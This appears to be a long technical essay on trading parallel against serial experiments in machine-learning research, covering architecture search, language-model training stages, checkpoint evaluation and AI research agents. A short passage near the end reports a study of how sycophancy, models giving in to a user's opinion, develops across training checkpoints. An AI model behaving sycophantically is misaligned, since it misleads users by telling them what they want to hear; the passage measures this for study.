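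The NASNet experiments also roughly show how much feedback between rounds helps. With equal computing resources, reinforcement learning found a cell just over one percentage point more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best from random search. But random search needs only one round. NASNet's GPUs spent an average of about two and a half hours on each small network, so with 20,000 GPUs, random search could have finished in that time instead of four days.

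Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each. Evolution was ahead early on, but reinforcement learning caught up by the end, and both beat random search.

### Sharing weights between candidates

These searches trained each network for hours only to measure its accuracy, then discarded its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this waste with ENAS, a method in which all candidates share weights.

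If a network has three layers and each can use any of three operations, there are 27 possible networks but only nine combinations of layer and operation. ENAS trains one large network that contains all nine and treats each candidate as a path through it, so it can score a candidate with weights that already exist. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did away with separate candidates during the search. At each connection, their program applies every possible operation and mixes the results. If operation $o$ has a score $\alpha_o$, its share of the mixture is

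$$\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}$$

These shares change smoothly with the scores, so the program can improve the scores by gradient descent, the same method that trains the weights. It alternates between adjusting the weights on one half of the training images and adjusting the scores on the other half. It then keeps the operations with the largest shares and trains the resulting network from scratch.

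This table from Liu and colleagues compares errors on CIFAR-10 for networks of similar size. All the networks were trained with cutout, which hides part of each image.

| Method | GPU-days of search | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| DARTS | 4 | 2.76% |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| Best of 24 random networks | 4 | 3.29% |

Weight sharing saved time even though it made the search much more sequential. One DARTS search updates the architecture about 19,500 times in a day on one GPU, or once every 4.4 seconds. Zoph and Le's search had only 16 rounds, but each took up to 42 hours. In the formula $T = D(t+a)$, the serial depth $D$ grew about 1,200-fold while the length of a round $t$ shrank about 34,000-fold. The largest saving in architecture search therefore came from reducing the compute each experiment needed rather than from running more experiments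 at once.

A network's performance with shared weights is only a rough guide to its quality, though. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that no candidate can reach its best performance while it shares its weights with the others. The program may therefore select a network that performs well with shared weights over one that would be better on its own.

### Random networks and better recipes

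The random networks in the table were already quite good, which suggests that much of the credit belongs to the people who designed the search space. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, examined this more closely. They combined random search with shared weights and got an average error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, close to the 2.76% for DARTS. On Penn Treebank, a small set of English text, they scored 55.5 compared with 55.7 for DARTS. (The measure is perplexity, where lower is better.)

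Li and Talwalkar also found that nobody could exactly reproduce any of the recent searches they reviewed, because none of the published code included the random seeds. Most of the papers reported only the best architecture, apparently from a single search. When Liu and colleagues retrained published architectures, they measured an error of 2.83% for NASNet-A, fairly close to the original 2.65%. But the ENAS cell for Penn Treebank scored 58.6 in their setup, compared with the 55.8 that Pham and colleagues had reported.

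Training methods can matter more than the architecture. Adding cutout alone reduced NASNet-A's error from 3.41% to 2.65%, a bigger improvement than DARTS made over random search. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019), by Antoine Yang and colleagues, compared the two effects systematically on CIFAR-10. The best training recipe was more than three percentage points better than the simplest, while the best search method beat random sampling by only 0.69 points. The best of just eight random architectures, trained with the best recipe, came within 0.25 points of the record.

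Search methods seem to matter more on larger data sets. *NASTransfer* (2020) confirmed that the training recipe matters on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet a more elaborate recipe lowered the accuracy of a DARTS network from 72.0% to 69.1%. A network from another search method, NAO, was more than eight points less accurate than the DARTS network with the simpler recipe. CIFAR-10, the small benchmark that most search papers relied on, may therefore have made their methods look more alike than they are.

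### Human designs catch up

Zoph and Le's clearest win was on Penn Treebank, where their network reached a perplexity of 62.4 (lower is better), compared with 66.0 for the best human design at the time. But within about two years, other researchers had trained the LSTM, a human design from 1997, to a perplexity of 58.8.

In image recognition, too, an older human design caught up with searched networks. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) returned to the ResNet, which people had designed in 2015. Better training alone raised the ImageNet accuracy of a 200-layer version from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes that people had already devised raised it to 83.4%. The resulting networks, called ResNet-RS, were about as accurate as EfficientNet, the leading family of searched networks, and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's chips. Two of the researchers, Barret Zoph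 and Jonathon Shlens, had also worked on NASNet.

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from a smaller ResNet and modernised it by hand, one change at a time. A newer training recipe raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, and design changes raised it to 82.0%. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, slightly beat a transformer of similar size that people had also designed. The researchers ran a short chain of experiments, choosing each step after studying earlier designs.

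### Where search did well

EfficientNet is still a good argument for search. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) used an automated search to find a small network, then enlarged it by a simple rule. Each step of the rule makes the network 1.2 times as deep and 1.1 times as wide, and the images 1.15 times as large in each direction, which roughly doubles the computation. The largest version reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet, matching an enlarged AmoebaNet with 8.4 times as many weights. However, people devised the enlargement rule, and it also improved human-designed networks.

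*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) applied evolutionary search to language models, starting from the transformer. Most of the improvement came from two simple changes. One squares the output of a standard function inside the network, and the other adds a small convolution to attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another. A version with 1.9 billion weights needed a third of the usual training computation to match an ordinary transformer on the paper's tests. Other developers have since adopted the squared function, including Nvidia in its Nemotron-4 models. Their adoption is better evidence that the change helps than a benchmark score from the team that ran the search.

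Search can also find training algorithms. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved short programs and simplified the result by hand into an algorithm called Lion. Lion needs less memory than Adam because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two. They reported that it needed up to five times less computation to pretrain some image models. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested Lion and several other methods on two language models and found that the gains vanished against a standard method whose learning rate fell fully by the end of training.

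*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave its search more freedom than any of these. It started from empty programs and basic mathematical operations, and evolution rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them. It is impressive that this worked at all, but the tasks were tiny and people already knew the main techniques.

### Ideas from outside the search space

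Two of the most important ideas in modern architectures came from human researchers. Researchers at Microsoft introduced residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, with the ResNet in 2015. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in June 2017. NASNet appeared a month later, and its controller could choose among 13 operations. None of them was attention, so the search could not have found a transformer no matter how many networks it trained.

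Zoph and Le's search depended on a similar borrowed idea. Modern human designs used skip connections, which let a layer's output bypass later layers, so Zoph and Le extended their search space to let the controller propose them. When they removed all the skip connections from one of their best networks, its error rose from 5.50% to 7.97%. That increase is far larger than any difference between the searched networks and the closest human designs.

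Giving the controller more freedom didn't always help. When Zoph and Le let it also choose how far each filter moves between positions, the error rate rose to 6.01%. It fell to 4.47% after they allowed pooling layers, which shrink the image, at two fixed positions and made the controller design layers in groups of three. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error rate to the final 3.65%.

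The survey *Automated Deep Learning* (2021) describes a continuing debate over whether building networks from repeated cells is too restrictive. It also reports criticism that networks from NASNet-like search spaces run slowly because they have too many internal connections.

The comparison is a little unfair to architecture search, because human research is also a broad search, in which thousands of researchers try ideas in parallel and don't publish most of their failures. Nobody knows how many GPU-days people used before they arrived at the transformer, so the compute used by architecture search may be less excessive than it looks. But unlike the controller, which could only choose from its list, people could change what they were searching for along the way.

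### Language models as designers

Language models can partly remove this restriction because they can write new code instead of choosing from a fixed list. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. The system mostly improves algorithms and code, not architectures. Google reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in training its Gemini models by 23%, which shortened total training time by 1%.

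AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications; a method from 1969 needs 49. Anyone can check that result, and Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) soon published a version that avoids complex numbers. The figures for Gemini are harder to verify because they come from Google's own systems.

ASI-Arch uses language models to design architectures directly. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported 1,773 experiments that used 20,000 GPU-hours and produced 106 new designs for linear attention, a cheaper form of the transformer's attention. They claimed the designs were state of the art and the number of discoveries grew in proportion to computing power. The number of designs that beat a baseline is a weak measure of progress, because a hundred small variations may be worth less than one new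 idea. The team also ran the comparisons itself, on small models, so the claims need independent confirmation at larger sizes.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, August 2026) is a case study of the opposite approach, running experiments one at a time. A single agent worked for about ten weeks on an unusual kind of transformer for images. It proposed a change, edited the code, submitted a training job and kept the change only if the result beat the best version so far. Its roughly 100 experiments used about 2,400 GPU-hours, which Zoph and Le's 800 GPUs would have used in three hours.

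About 90% of the elapsed time was spent training or waiting in the cluster's queue. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast agent would have made the whole process only 1.1 times as fast.

Safdar and Saadeldin avoided parallel runs because they thought these would make it harder to tell what each change had done. That is a good reason not to combine several untested changes in one run, but separate runs from the same starting point keep the effects apart. The agent's record suggests that such runs would have saved a lot of time. In one stretch of 29 experiments on CIFAR-10, the agent rejected 23 changes. A rejected change leaves the network as it was, so the agent could have started several experiments at once on the assumption that each would fail, which would have been right 79% of the time. By the earlier formula for following the most likely path, five runs at a time would have given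 about 3.3 useful steps per round, and the 29 experiments would have taken about nine rounds. The saving would have been smaller if the agent needed to understand each failure before choosing the next test.

Extra breadth would probably not have solved the agent's larger problem, which was running out of useful ideas. Its first change added a standard part of the transformer that the starting design lacked, and this provided about 80% of the total improvement on CIFAR-10. During those 29 experiments, the few successful changes raised accuracy by an average of only 0.17 percentage points. Progress resumed after people gave the agent access to research papers and encouraged it to change the code instead of just the settings. The share of experiments that changed the code then rose from 5% to 76%. Because the agent received the papers and the encouragement together, it isn't clear how much the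 papers helped.

The study covers only one run, with no human researcher for comparison on the same problem. On ImageNet, 18 experiments raised accuracy only from 77.65% to 77.91%, which left the network behind the best designs. Three training settings that the agent had chosen on CIFAR-10 were wrong for a larger network on a harder data set, and the agent revisited them only after people told it to.

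## Language model development: overlapping pretraining, post-training and evaluation

Architecture searches and hyperparameter sweeps compare networks that a laboratory can train separately. The stages of developing a single language model are harder to overlap, because each one starts from the previous stage's weights. A team can't guess those weights, but it can start post-training with an **intermediate checkpoint**, a copy of the weights from partway through pretraining, while the original run continues. Making the copy takes almost no resources, but the results may not hold for the finished model.

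### Fifty-six days for one model

Developers often report how much money they spent training a model. DeepSeek, for example, reported $5.576 million for V3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the elapsed time for Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights that the Allen Institute for AI trained on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs.

| Stage | Training material | Days | Ends on day |
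|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of general text | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens of selected text, maths and code | 1.5 | 46 |
| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | 1 | 47 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 2 | 49 |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | About 2 | 51 |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for the model's own answers | 5 | 56 |

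The team already ran some experiments in parallel within the stages. It ran midtraining twice at the same time, each run on half the cluster, and merged the results. For supervised fine-tuning, it tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then took about 12 hours to evaluate the results and choose a checkpoint.

Overlapping these stages could not have saved much. The first three took 47 of the 56 days, so even if post-training had taken no time, the project would have been only 1.19 times as fast.

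But the 56 days cover only the final training. The team had already developed its recipe (the data, settings and order of steps) on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, and applied it to the large model with few changes. A laboratory that has to develop part of its recipe on the large model could gain much more from overlap.

Reinforcement learning can also last much longer than five days. After releasing the model, the team continued its best run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. Because this used only 224 GPUs, it increased the computing by less than a tenth, although it increased the calendar time by more than a third.

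### Post-training a half-trained base

A team can use an intermediate checkpoint to learn, before pretraining ends, which example answers help, whether its reward system has loopholes and whether its software works. Much of what it learns should still be useful afterwards. A checkpoint is less reliable for predicting how good the finished model will be.

A checkpoint from the middle of a run is an imperfect preview of the finished model, partly because it hasn't yet had the quick improvement that a falling learning rate brings towards the end. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints from a run of 160 billion tokens with separate models whose full training runs were only 20 or 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints were consistently worse than the separate models that had seen the same amount of text. A team can get a fairer preview by copying a checkpoint and training the copy briefly with a falling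 learning rate, though this takes some extra computing.

Test scores before post-training can also rank checkpoints wrongly. *No Second Run* (2026) describes 801-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights that a new team trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. The team found that the ranking of its base models by test score didn't hold after post-training, so it tested checkpoints after a small amount of fine-tuning. At times the base scores seemed to have plateaued while the fine-tuned versions were still improving.

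The Olmo team used a similar check during midtraining. Different people tested individual data sources in parallel, and the team then trained on combined mixes to see how good the base model was and how well it responded to post-training. The team therefore did a small part of post-training early, while it could still change the data.

### Adding old post-training to a new base

If a team has post-trained an early checkpoint and a better base then becomes available, it doesn't necessarily have to start again. It can subtract the early base's weights from the post-trained model's weights and add the difference to the new base:

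$$\theta_{\text{new, post}} = \theta_{\text{new, base}} + (\theta_{\text{old, post}} - \theta_{\text{old, base}})$$

This takes no training, only one subtraction and one addition for each weight. As in population-based training, the two models need the same architecture. They also need to split text into tokens the same way.

*Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the method to build chat models for other languages. The team trained the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 base model on 3.1 billion more tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the difference in weights between Meta's chat model and the original base. GPT-4 graded the answers out of ten. The table also shows a separate Chinese version of Llama.

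| Method | Traditional Chinese model | Chinese-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Add the difference | 7.03 | 7.07 |
| Fine-tune on example answers | 6.13 | 7.58 |
| Fine-tune, then add the difference | 7.37 | 7.86 |

Adding the difference worked better than fine-tuning for one model and worse for the other. Doing both worked best for each model, which suggests that the difference is most useful as a supplement to new training.

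At Meta, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, tried the method on an ordinary model upgrade. They took the difference between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 and added it to the base of Llama 3.1. These are some of their scores for the models with 70 billion weights, with averages over all 12 tests:

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3, post-trained | Llama 3.1 base plus difference | Llama 3.1, post-trained |
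|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 78.5 | 82.0 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 81.5 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 1.3 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 95.4 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 16.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 66.2 |
| Using software tools (API-Bank) | 13.3 | 85.2 | 82.9 | 90.0 |
| Average of all 12 tests | | 76.2 | 75.9 | 80.1 |

Cao and colleagues emphasise that the combined model reaches about 95% of the performance of Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1, but the old post-trained Llama 3 also reaches 95%. Although the method greatly raised the base model's very low scores in maths and tool use, it didn't produce a clearly better assistant than the one Meta already had. With 8 billion weights, the combined model averaged 59.9, compared with 58.9 for the old one.

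The new 70-billion-parameter base model may have had little improvement to pass on, since it was no better than the old one on several tests. Cao and colleagues suggest that Meta's more thorough post-training of Llama 3.1 explains part of the remaining gap. If so, adding the difference preserves the old recipe's results fairly well, but it also preserves the recipe's weaknesses, such as competition maths.

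*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) found that fine-tuning one model and adding the resulting weight changes to another works best when the two models are "linearly connected", meaning roughly that a blend of their weights also makes a good model. Nearby checkpoints from one run are more likely to meet this condition than models trained separately. The paper also found that the combined model is a good starting point for further fine-tuning. A team could therefore post-train an early checkpoint, add the weight changes to the final base model, and use the remaining time to correct any mismatch with more fine-tuning.

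### When more pretraining makes post-training worse

A newer checkpoint isn't always better to post-train. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, though, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on science questions. Overall, it was no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. They call this effect **catastrophic overtraining**.

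Springer and colleagues had tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for every checkpoint, so a poor rate probably doesn't explain the drop. But the checkpoints came from a single run with a falling pretraining learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. To separate the two effects, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, giving each a complete learning-rate schedule.

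They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. If $L(T)$ is the base model's loss on general text after $T$ tokens and $\Delta(T)$ is the damage from fine-tuning, the loss afterwards is

$$L_{\text{after}}(T) = L(T) + \Delta(T)$$

As $T$ grows, $L$ falls and $\Delta$ rises. More pretraining helps until $\Delta$ rises faster than $L$ falls. A higher fine-tuning rate does more damage, so pretraining stops helping at a smaller $T$.

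A learning rate that worked well on a half-trained base may therefore be too high for the finished one. A lower rate does less damage but also limits what the model can learn from the new examples. The team can probably keep most of its data and software, but it should retune the learning rate on the final base. The Olmo team's sweep of four rates shows how to do this in one round.

It isn't clear how much this matters for larger models. Springer and colleagues didn't find the effect in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B and 170 for Olmo 3 Think. They left reinforcement learning for future work.

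### Changing a model without restarting it

Sometimes a team wants to change the model or its training partway through a run. Starting again is safe, but every change then requires a new full run. OpenAI avoided this when training OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the team video game Dota 2 by reinforcement learning and beat the world champions in April 2019.

The run lasted ten months. During this time the researchers changed the network, gave the program access to more of the game's features and had to keep up with new versions of the game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they carried the trained weights over, which they call **surgery**. Where possible, they built a new network that behaved exactly like the old one at first:

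$$\hat{\pi}(o) = \pi(o) \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

Here $\pi$ gives the old network's probability of choosing each action, and $\hat{\pi}$ gives the new one's. If the new network has an extra input, for example, the researchers can set the weights on its connections to zero, so that the input has no effect until further training changes those weights. For some changes to the game, they could match the old network only approximately.

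The team performed more than 20 surgeries, about one every two weeks, and many other attempts failed. It switched to a new version of the game eight days before playing the champions, which it could not have done if it had needed to restart training from scratch.

Afterwards, OpenAI trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Berner and colleagues say this took two months, although the dates they give, 18 May to 12 June 2019, are less than four weeks apart. Using the two-month figure, they calculate that restarting after each of 20 major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten, and used about four times as much computing as the original run. They acknowledge that the team would have made fewer changes if it had to restart each time.

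Rerun used about a fifth of the original run's computing, yet it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Surgery had left the older program weaker than one trained from scratch. But the researchers could not have started with Rerun, because they discovered its design through the changes they made during the original run. The two runs together took 12 months, which suggests that a sensible compromise is to use surgery while the design is changing and then restart once at the end.

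Language model developers make similar repairs. Marin, an open project that documents its training runs, started training a 32-billion-weight model with a recipe that had worked at 8 billion. After 70,000 to 80,000 steps, the loss became unstable. The model card lists a restart and a change of training algorithm before the team added QK-Norm, a standard component that keeps some of the numbers inside attention from growing too large. The team wrote in its log that it had thought it could do without QK-Norm, partly because its trials at 22 and 70 billion weights had gone smoothly. When it added QK-Norm, the team kept the existing weights and gradually raised the learning rate again instead of starting over.

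Restarting a run early wastes less compute than restarting it late, and the new weights are unaffected by earlier mistakes. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that the company restarted training SmolLM3, a small model, after 1 trillion of its 11 trillion tokens. The 801 team planned for restarts, stopping one pilot run at 1 trillion tokens and a second at 3 trillion before training the final model on 11.8 trillion.

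At 1 trillion tokens, the three runs averaged 47.8, 52.0 and 56.8 on the same 22 tests. Together they used 15.8 trillion tokens, less than half of what three complete runs would have needed. The team changed the data and the recipe at the same time, so the scores don't show which changes helped.

### Testing a model that is still changing

Evaluation can begin early too, but some results go out of date quickly. *How2Everything* (2026) tested many versions of OLMo 2 on How2Bench, a benchmark of instructions for practical tasks. The version with 7 billion weights scored:

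| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| 40% of the way through pretraining | 7.7 |
| End of pretraining | 10.4 |
| After midtraining | 22.3 |
| After post-training | 27.4 |

The last 60% of pretraining added less than three points, while the much shorter midtraining stage added almost 12. An evaluator who extended the trend from pretraining would have badly underestimated the finished model. But in the version with a billion weights, post-training slightly lowered the score.

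Behaviour can be even harder to predict than skill. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studied how models give in to a user's opinion across 29 families of checkpoints. It compared each checkpoint's question-by-question pattern of giving in with the released model's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Of the 405 comparisons that used a pretraining checkpoint, 403 scored below 0.10.

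For Olmo 3 and a related model, Tülu 3, the match rose to between 0.39 and 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning and to between 0.78 and 0.97 after preference tuning. Reinforcement learning then changed it little. But in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, most of the pattern formed during reinforcement learning, and in SmolLM3 it formed in the last stages of training. How early a developer can usefully test for this behaviour therefore depends on the training recipe.

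Evaluators outside the company face the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated cyberattack, which the earlier checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10. If the difference is real, a report on the earlier checkpoint alone would have understated the later one's success rate by half.

Ten runs are too few to be sure that the later checkpoint is better. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the later one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. Detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% with reasonable reliability takes about 40 runs per checkpoint. These runs are independent, so an evaluator with enough machines can do them all at once.

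If an early checkpoint can carry out an attack, developers have good reason to prepare safeguards before the final model is ready, but a checkpoint's failure doesn't show that the final model will fail too. Testers can use early versions to fix their testing software and find difficult cases, but they still need to repeat the important tests on the version that the company will release.

### From 100 days to 61

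The Olmo 3 schedule gives a rough idea of how much time overlap can save. Suppose a laboratory trains a model of this size and needs 30 days to develop the post-training recipe on it and 14 days for evaluation. Those two figures are invented, and the others come from Ettinger and colleagues.

| Work | Days if done in sequence | Days with overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, midtraining and long-context training | 0–47 | 0–47 |
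| Developing the post-training recipe | 47–77 | 17–47 |
| Post-training the final base | 77–86 | 47–56 |
| Evaluating the final model | 86–100 | 56–61 |

With overlap, the team starts developing the post-training recipe on a checkpoint from about 30% of the way through pretraining. It still allows nine days to post-train the final base model, including retuning the learning rate. The testers prepare on early versions and need only five days with the final model. The project takes 61 days instead of 100.

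The saving could easily be smaller. Recipe development now needs machines at the same time as pretraining. If the laboratory takes a quarter of the cluster away from pretraining for 30 days, the project finishes about a week later. Part of the recipe may also fail on the final base model. By the earlier formula for overlap, a 30% chance of 20 extra days of work would reduce the average saving by another six days.

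Pretraining and the two short stages after it now account for 47 of the 61 days, so they largely determine how long development takes. Using more machines for a single training run can shorten it, but usually with diminishing returns. Early in OpenAI Five's training, using about eight times as many machines to process eight times as much data per update made learning about 2.5 times as fast. Language models may scale better or worse than this.

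If the final reinforcement learning run lasted as long as the one for Olmo 3.1, the overlapped project would take 82 days, and post-training's share would rise to more than a third of the total. Developing the recipe on early checkpoints would not shorten that run.

The laboratory could also start pretraining its next model on day 47, while a smaller group of machines finishes the current one. Hugging Face advises teams to build a new model every two or three months because teams learn by training models. Starting one every 47 days would produce nearly eight models a year instead of six.

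But the second model would start two weeks before the first model's final results were available. The laboratory couldn't apply lessons that depended on those results until it started the third model on day 94. If it finished each model before starting the next, it could apply them to the second model on day 61.

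## AI research agents: many parallel workers against one long chain

A laboratory that starts a new model every 47 days still has to decide what to change in each one. AI agents now run some of the small experiments that inform those decisions, and a laboratory can make as many copies of an agent as it likes. During 2026, several groups tested whether one agent working for a long time achieves more on a fixed budget than several working in parallel. Their results seem to conflict. Parallel agents did better than a single agent in Meta's tests, slightly worse on a set of engineering problems, and equally well at improving a small language model.

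### Autoresearch with one GPU and with 16

Several of these studies use autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent receives a program that trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one GPU. It edits the program, runs it, and measures how well the model predicts unseen text, in bits per byte (lower is better). It keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. Planning and setup add about a minute, so the agent completes about ten experiments an hour. In Karpathy's first overnight run, the agent found about 20 improvements that together cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11%.

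SkyPilot, a tool for running jobs on many machines, let Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code use 16 GPUs for the same task. In about eight hours, the agent submitted around 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results, and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974. According to SkyPilot's blog, one GPU would have needed about 72 hours, nine times as long.

However, the toolmaker, which has an interest in the result, only simulated the 72-hour search. Seventy-two hours is roughly how long 700 experiments take at ten an hour, so the ninefold speed-up mostly reflects throughput, 90 valid experiments an hour instead of ten. The comparison assumes that a single agent would have needed as many experiments. An agent that reads every result before choosing its next test might have needed fewer, or it might have got stuck.

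Even on these figures, the extra GPUs were not fully productive. Sixteen GPUs could have run about 160 such experiments an hour, but the agent used 128 GPU-hours for work that one GPU could have done in 72 hours.

When it had more GPUs, the agent ran rounds of 10 to 13 experiments instead of testing one change at a time, often varying two settings in a grid. In one round it compared six network widths and found that a much wider network was better. At about 12 experiments per round, the serial depth of 700 experiments fell from 700 to about 60.

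About three quarters of the improvement came from the first 200 experiments, and the last 200 added almost nothing. Some of the later progress may also reflect faster hardware rather than better settings. Three of the 16 GPUs were a faster type that fitted more training into five minutes, and identical settings scored about 0.005 lower on them. The agent detected this and began screening ideas on the slower GPUs and repeating the best few on the faster ones. But the total gain after the first 420 experiments was only 0.003, less than the difference between the two types of GPU.

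### Meta's AIRA2

Meta's research agent AIRA2 provides a better test, because its developers actually ran it with different numbers of GPUs. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe an evolutionary search that works like this:

1. A central program keeps a population of solutions and their scores.
2. Whenever a worker becomes free, the program picks a solution for it to improve. In 15% of cases it picks two solutions for the worker to combine.
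3. The worker, a language model agent with its own GPU, examines the data, writes and debugs code, and submits a new solution.
4. The program scores the solution and adds it to the population. The worker starts its next job without waiting for the others.

The program favours good solutions but doesn't always pick the best one. If there are $M$ solutions, it picks the one with rank $r$ with probability

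$$p(r) = \frac{(M-r+1)^5}{1^5 + 2^5 + \dots + M^5}$$

With ten solutions, the best has a 45% chance and the second best 27%.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, with three runs per contest. The table shows the average percentile the agent would have reached among the human entrants. All but the last row use the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro.

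| Setup | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight GPUs, no shared results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Eight GPUs with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Four GPUs achieved in three hours what one GPU achieved in 24, an eightfold speed-up from four times the hardware. Going from four GPUs to eight helped a little in the first three hours but made no real difference after 24 or 72 hours. A newer language model helped much more. With eight GPUs, Gemini 3.1 did as well in three hours as Gemini 3.0 did in 24.

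Eight GPUs also beat one when both had used the same total GPU time. The lead was 3.1 percentile points at 24 GPU-hours, 5.2 at 96 and 7.5 at 144. (The standard errors of the individual scores are between three and four points, so the smallest of these gaps could be luck.)

One GPU could run the same experiments in turn and reach the same solutions, so if it does worse with equal GPU time, the reason must be how it searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think a single worker tends to get stuck refining its early solutions, while eight workers begin with a varied population. A single worker that started with eight different solutions might therefore close much of the gap, although it would still take eight times as long.

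In the fourth row of the table, eight workers kept producing solutions from scratch, and the system selected the best. This is best-of-N, with N growing throughout the run. This method was far ahead of the single GPU after three hours, but levelled off and finished only 1.7 points ahead. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that parallel workers need to share results. But the workers in this test also couldn't build on their own previous attempts. Eight workers that each built on their own results, without sharing them, might have done considerably better.

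### How many workers replace three days?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores with one, two, four and eight workers. For $N$ workers running for $t$ hours, the expected percentile is

$$P = 100\,\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = 0.973\,\log_{10}(2.631\,t+1)\,\log_{10}(4.854\,N+1)$$

With base-10 logarithms, the formula comes within about two points of every score in the first three rows of the table. One worker running for 72 hours should reach the 63rd percentile. Solving for $N$ gives the number of workers that should reach the same score sooner. The figures below are calculated from the formula, and those for more than eight workers are extrapolations.

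| Hours | Workers needed | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1 | 72 |
| 24 | 1.7 | 41 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 31 |
| 3 | 14 | 42 |
| 1 | 270 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 13,000 | 6,500 |

Shortening the search from three days to eight hours takes four workers and saves more than half the GPU time. Shortening it to three hours still uses less GPU time than the original search. But shortening it to one hour takes about 270 workers, and shortening it to half an hour takes almost 50 times that number.

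By the same formula, the best way to divide a fixed budget of $C$ GPU-hours is to use about $\sqrt{0.54\,C}$ workers. With 72 GPU-hours, that means running six workers for 12 hours, with an expected percentile of 68.5. The best number of workers grows with the square root of the budget, so a laboratory with four times the budget should use twice as many workers for twice as long. The best breadth also grows with a square root in the rule for testing catalysts in batches.

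Very short searches probably need more workers than the table suggests. According to the formula, going from four to eight workers should have added about four points at 24 hours, but it added only 0.6. The formula also implies that enough workers can reach a perfect score in any amount of time, however short. That can't be right for contests where a good solution takes hours to train, and AIRA2 allowed a single program to run for up to nine hours.

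Hambardzumyan and colleagues also adapted the formula to Gemini 3.1 using only runs with one and two workers, then predicted the scores for eight. The typical error was 3.6 points, which is fairly good. But the adapted formula gives 62 at three hours, while the measured score was 71.7, so it seems least reliable for short runs.

### The same 256 attempts in shorter chains

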